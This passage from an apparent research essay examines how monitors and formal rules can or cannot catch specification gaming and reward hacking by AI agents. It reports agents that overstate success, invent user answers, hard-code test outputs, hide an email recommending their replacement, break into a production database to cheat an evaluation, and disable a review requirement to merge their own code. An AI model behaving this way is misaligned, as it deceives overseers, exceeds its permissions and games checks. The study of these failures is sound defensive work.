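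## Which gaming escapes every checkable specification?

A developer can fix many misses by improving the log or correcting a rule. But some gaming gets through even when the monitor receives every event, every predicate is accurate, and every rule matches its author's intent, because the rules don't cover everything the developer wants.

### Instructions with two meanings

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess experiment on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November. The prompt told the model that the test measured "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. In all 20 games, Astra used Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Astra won 19 games, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

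Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition that didn't mention engines or tools: what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra used the engine in none of the next five games and lost them all. Changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning", with no definition, had nearly the same effect, and Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. These samples are small. A true rate as high as 45% could produce no engine use in five games. But chance can't plausibly explain the drop from 20 out of 20.

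A monitor can easily check `G ¬engine`, "the agent never runs an engine", but it can't determine whether that rule belongs in the specification. If "your ability" includes the tools in the model's environment, none of the 20 games involves gaming and the rule raises 20 false alarms. If it means unaided play, leaving the rule out causes 20 misses. The traces are the same under both readings, so a better log wouldn't help.

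Hoang concludes that the original prompt gives only weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule. That seems right, although Astra's failure to mention the engine counts against it. Anyone measuring chess ability would want to know about an engine, whatever they meant by "ability". A rule requiring the agent to disclose engine use would therefore have flagged all 20 games without anyone having to settle what the word means.

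Brendan Long objects in a comment on Hoang's post that a tester can try many phrasings and see which one works, while an ordinary user has to get the wording right before the agent acts. Hoang tried 41 variations. The ambiguity is also easier to notice in hindsight. In an earlier chess study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues simply told models to win against an engine. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the game without further prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after learning that normal play wouldn't work.

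### Exploits nobody foresaw

In an older hardware example, described in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), an evolutionary search was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One evolved circuit instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A developer who knew about this could test the circuit away from other computers, but few people would think to write a rule against receiving radio before seeing this happen.

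Some rules can catch an exploit that nobody imagined. An allow-list, for example, permits only the actions it names. In 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent involved as recognising that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A rule that agents may contact only certain servers would have flagged the attack, even if nobody had predicted it, as long as Hugging Face's production systems weren't on the list.

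An allow-list raises more false alarms, because an honest agent may need a server that the developer forgot to list. It also works only for kinds of action that someone has thought to restrict. The people who evolved the circuit could have listed every permitted component and still have overlooked the signals in the room.

Großmann warns that almost any harmful result can be called unintended afterwards, and argues for fixing the target in advance. A developer can still add a rule after discovering an exploit, but should be careful about relabelling old runs as gaming. A clean record under the old rules is also weak evidence that no gaming occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

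### Quality that no program can measure

In the data-entry environment built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up a summary of an article whose file was empty. A contract like Song's, which requires agents to report missing information, would catch this.

A persuasive but empty report is much harder to catch. Suppose a manager asks an agent whether the company should start selling in Brazil. A program can check that every cited source exists, that every figure appears in one of those sources, and that the report covers costs, competitors and regulation. An agent could pass every check with accurate figures and confident paragraphs that don't help the manager decide.

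The developer could add a predicate `useful` and have a language model evaluate it. But a report written to persuade may also get a favourable verdict from the model, and if that verdict is also a training reward, training reinforces such reports. Our assumption that predicates are accurate excludes this problem, because an accurate `useful` predicate would already contain the judgement that the developer doesn't know how to automate.

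### False statements about the work

Agents also misdescribe what they have done. Zhang's figure of about 2% for severe overstatements of success comes from the public part of the 8,600 coding sessions, where the rate was 1.8%. The rate was 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions and about 1% overall. Milder cases were far more common. Some overstatement appeared in 34.7% of the public sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's.

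A monitor can check many of these statements against the log. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a software plan, but the question tool was broken and returned an empty reply all 16 times. The agent invented the user's answers and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. It then presented a summary, and the user asked where the answers had come from. A rule requiring every recorded decision to match a non-empty reply would have caught the first invented answer.

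The statements below are based on Zhang's examples, except the last.

| The agent's statement | What the log can show | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 tests pass | whether the agent ran them, and the result | yes |
| The user chose to merge automatically | whether any reply contains that choice | yes |
| The new link works and is in the sidebar | the agent never saw the page, which was behind a login | it can show that the agent didn't check, but the link may be there |
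| These test failures have nothing to do with my change | whether the agent tested the old code | only if it did |
| The code is now easier to maintain | the changes to the code | no |

For the third and fourth statements, a monitor can enforce the weaker rule that the agent must not say it has verified something unless the log contains a suitable check. Testing the old version of the code after the run can also settle the fourth statement. The last statement is another judgement of quality.

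Zhang found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the language-model judge had to search the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. An order rule easily catches an omission if someone has named the missing step. For example, a monitor can check "the agent calls its code ready to merge only if a reviewer has approved it since the last edit" by storing one bit. But nobody can list every fact that a user would want to hear, so such rules will miss some omissions.

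These rules also depend on a labeller to identify claims about the tests. It can easily recognise "All 256 tests pass" as one, but may not be able to determine whether "Everything works perfectly" is.

### What undecidability rules out

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Computes the intended function" is normally such a property, so no algorithm can decide it for every program.

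The leap-year task gives a short proof that no algorithm can always tell whether a given date function is correct. Given any program H, we can build a date function D that first runs H and then applies the correct leap-year rule. If H finishes, D gives the right answer for every date. If H runs forever, D never answers. An algorithm that could always tell whether a given date function was correct could therefore always tell whether a given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

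In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Großmann uses the term "universal alignment verifier" for an algorithm that decides whether any given program has a chosen safety property. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for every non-trivial property. But the theorem still allows people to show that a particular program lacks the property by finding one bad output, or to prove a particular program correct, as they do in Dafny and Lean. Großmann also points out that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

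The leap-year bug is easy to test exhaustively. If the function accepts years from 1 to 9999, there are only 9,999 possible 29 February dates. A developer with a trusted leap-year rule can try them all and count any call that takes longer than a second as a failure.

Even when a program has too many possible inputs to test, a monitor can often check the outputs the program produces. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, describe programs that supply each output with a certificate that a much simpler program can validate. For sorting, the certificate lists where each number in the output came from in the input. If the input is [2, 1, 1] and the output is [1, 1, 2], the certificate can be [2, 3, 1], because the output's numbers were second, third and first in the input.

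The validator checks three things:

- The output is in order.
- Each output number equals the input number at the position given in the certificate.
- No position appears twice in the certificate.

Without the third check, a program could return [1, 1, 1] with the certificate [2, 2, 2]. All three checks take time proportional to the length of the list, so the validator doesn't have to sort anything. The sorting program can be arbitrarily complicated or untrustworthy, because a false certificate fails validation.

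Such checks establish only that one output is right. The same is true of the probabilistic program checkers that Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed. Mori and Itoh explain that a checker verifies a program's output on a specified input. That is often enough for a monitor, since its purpose is to check the current run.

An empty report escapes because the developer lacks a usable statement of the intent, not because usefulness is undecidable. If reports can't exceed 10,000 characters, there are finitely many of them, and a program containing a complete list of the useful ones could recognise them all. Such a program exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to write the list.

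### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues proved a different kind of limit, about rewards instead of programs. They distinguish an agent's true reward, which represents what the designer wants, from its proxy reward, which serves as the metric. A policy π gives the agent's probability of taking each action in each state. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the policy's expected total true reward and expected total proxy reward, both with later rewards counting for less.

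The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy prefers the policy that is truly worse. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. When neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy in such a set the same value, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward.

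The theorem assumes a finite number of states, all of them reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The policies and rewards depend on the current state, not on how the agent got there, though a state can include a record of earlier events.

The theorem holds because an open set of policies allows small changes to a policy in every direction. If a small change raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, the policies before and after it are a hackable pair. The set has no hackable pairs only if the two rewards rise and fall together throughout it, and then they rank the policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem along these lines.

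Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. The proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. If the robot can also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, always cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else has a value of 0.5 on both measures, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true value is lower.

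For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects one condition of this result. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Two policies always lie on one line, so any two non-constant rewards must rank them either the same way or in opposite order.

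### Does blocking some behaviour get around the theorem?

A gate that blocks test edits seems to avoid the theorem. The set of policies that never edit a test contains no open set, because a tiny change in probabilities could make an edit possible. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to that set as it stands.

But the same gate can also be described as changing the environment and leaving the set of policies as large as before. The agent can still try to edit a test with any probability, but the attempt leaves the file unchanged. The theorem still applies, because it holds in any environment that meets its conditions, and this one does. If the gate's decision depends on earlier events, the monitor's state can be added to the environment's state, which for an LTL rule keeps the number of states finite.

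The remaining policies in the leap-year task still have this problem. An agent that always hard-codes the expected output scores 1 on average and never repairs the function. An agent that attempts an honest repair might succeed 80% of the time and score 0.8, so the metric still ranks it lower. Considering only policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help either, because Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain open sets.

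The theorem does not apply to an agent restricted to a finite set of fixed procedures. However, the result for finite sets guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so the developer's metric may still be hackable.

Gates can still be useful. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. For example, a proxy that fails to reward a dishwashing agent for solving climate change is hackable under their definition, but no agent will discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the available policies or how hard the agent optimises.

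A later definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what a developer cares about. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

By this standard, blocking an exploit can prevent hacking. Suppose an agent repairs 60% of functions before training. If training teaches it to edit the tests every time, it repairs none, which is hacking. If a gate blocks those edits and the best remaining policy repairs 75%, there is no hacking, even though the metric still misranks some pairs of policies. But if the best remaining policy is to hard-code the answers, the agent still repairs none, and the gate has not prevented hacking.

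### If a rule is checkable, why isn't it in the metric?

An obvious objection to using monitors to catch specification gaming is that they seem to add nothing. If a developer could write down the intent in a form that a program can check, the developer would use it as the metric, and there would be nothing left to game. If the developer can't write it down, the monitor must be checking something other than the intent.

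*The Check Becomes the Spec*, a 2026 blog post, raises a version of this worry about contracts that let a coding agent finish only when certain checks pass. Such a contract replaces the question of whether the agent lied about being done with the question of whether passing the checks means the work is done, which can't be answered automatically. The post mentions a software library that scored almost perfectly in an experiment even though no user could import it.

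The objection is right when a complete specification exists. A developer with a full postcondition for sorting should score the agent on that rather than on two examples plus a monitor. Likewise, the simplest remedy for the boat in CoastRunners was to reward finishing the race. These cases also show that people do leave checkable parts of the intent out of the metric, so the objection is better as advice than as a description of what they do.

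Even where no complete specification exists, a rule can be useful if it states a necessary condition, meaning one that every acceptable run satisfies. Such a rule can remove some gaming without raising any false alarms. For example, nobody can define a useful market report, but a rule can require that the report's figures have a source.

In practice, few rules are strictly necessary conditions for acceptable behavior. The test-file rule flags an honest programmer who corrects a faulty test, and a rule against engines is necessary only under one reading of the chess prompt. So this reply justifies a monitor only if the developer has checked its rule against acceptable runs as well as bad ones.

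A stronger reply is that rules can cover the process while the metric covers the outcome. In one of Zhang's sessions, the main branch required an approving review before anyone could merge code. The agent switched that requirement off, merged its own unreviewed code and switched the requirement back on. The automated tests had passed and the final settings were the same as before, so a metric based on the end state would have missed the violation, but a rule that approval must come before a merge catches it.

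The developer could add the process rules to the metric too, but a single score can let a good outcome make up for a violation, and training on the rules weakens them as evidence. A separate monitor can also act before the merge, when a score for the finished run would come too late. Monitors can therefore still be used to catch particular violations, even though the objection defeats the idea that they can certify that an agent met the intent.

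### What can catch each kind of gaming?

Public complaints are a poor guide to which kinds of gaming matter most. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which 45 (1.2%) involve test tampering and 87 (2.4%) involve faking a metric. Users can report only what they notice, so the collection would miss cases where they believed an agent's misleading account of its work.

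The table gives the simplest method that could catch each behaviour. It no longer assumes a complete log, because some gaming becomes visible once the developer records more. The sales and email examples come from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' environments.

| Behaviour | Caught by | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off a review requirement, merges code, then restores the requirement | order rule | a record of reviews and merges |
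| Claims that tests pass without running them after the last edit | order rule | a labeller that recognises the claim |
| Hard-codes the outputs that the tests expect | contract | a way to check the function's answers on other inputs |
| Meets a sales quota by logging a sale with too large a discount | contract | the discount limit |
| Hides an email that recommends replacing the agent with a better assistant | comparing runs | a matching email about a different product |
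| Copies a bug fix from the internet when the task forbids it | better observation | a network log |
| Uses a chess engine in a test of "your ability" | none, until someone defines the phrase | a decision about what the test measures |
| Picks up a nearby computer's signal instead of generating one | none, until someone thinks of it | a test away from other computers |
| Writes a persuasive but empty report | none | a reader who knows the subject |
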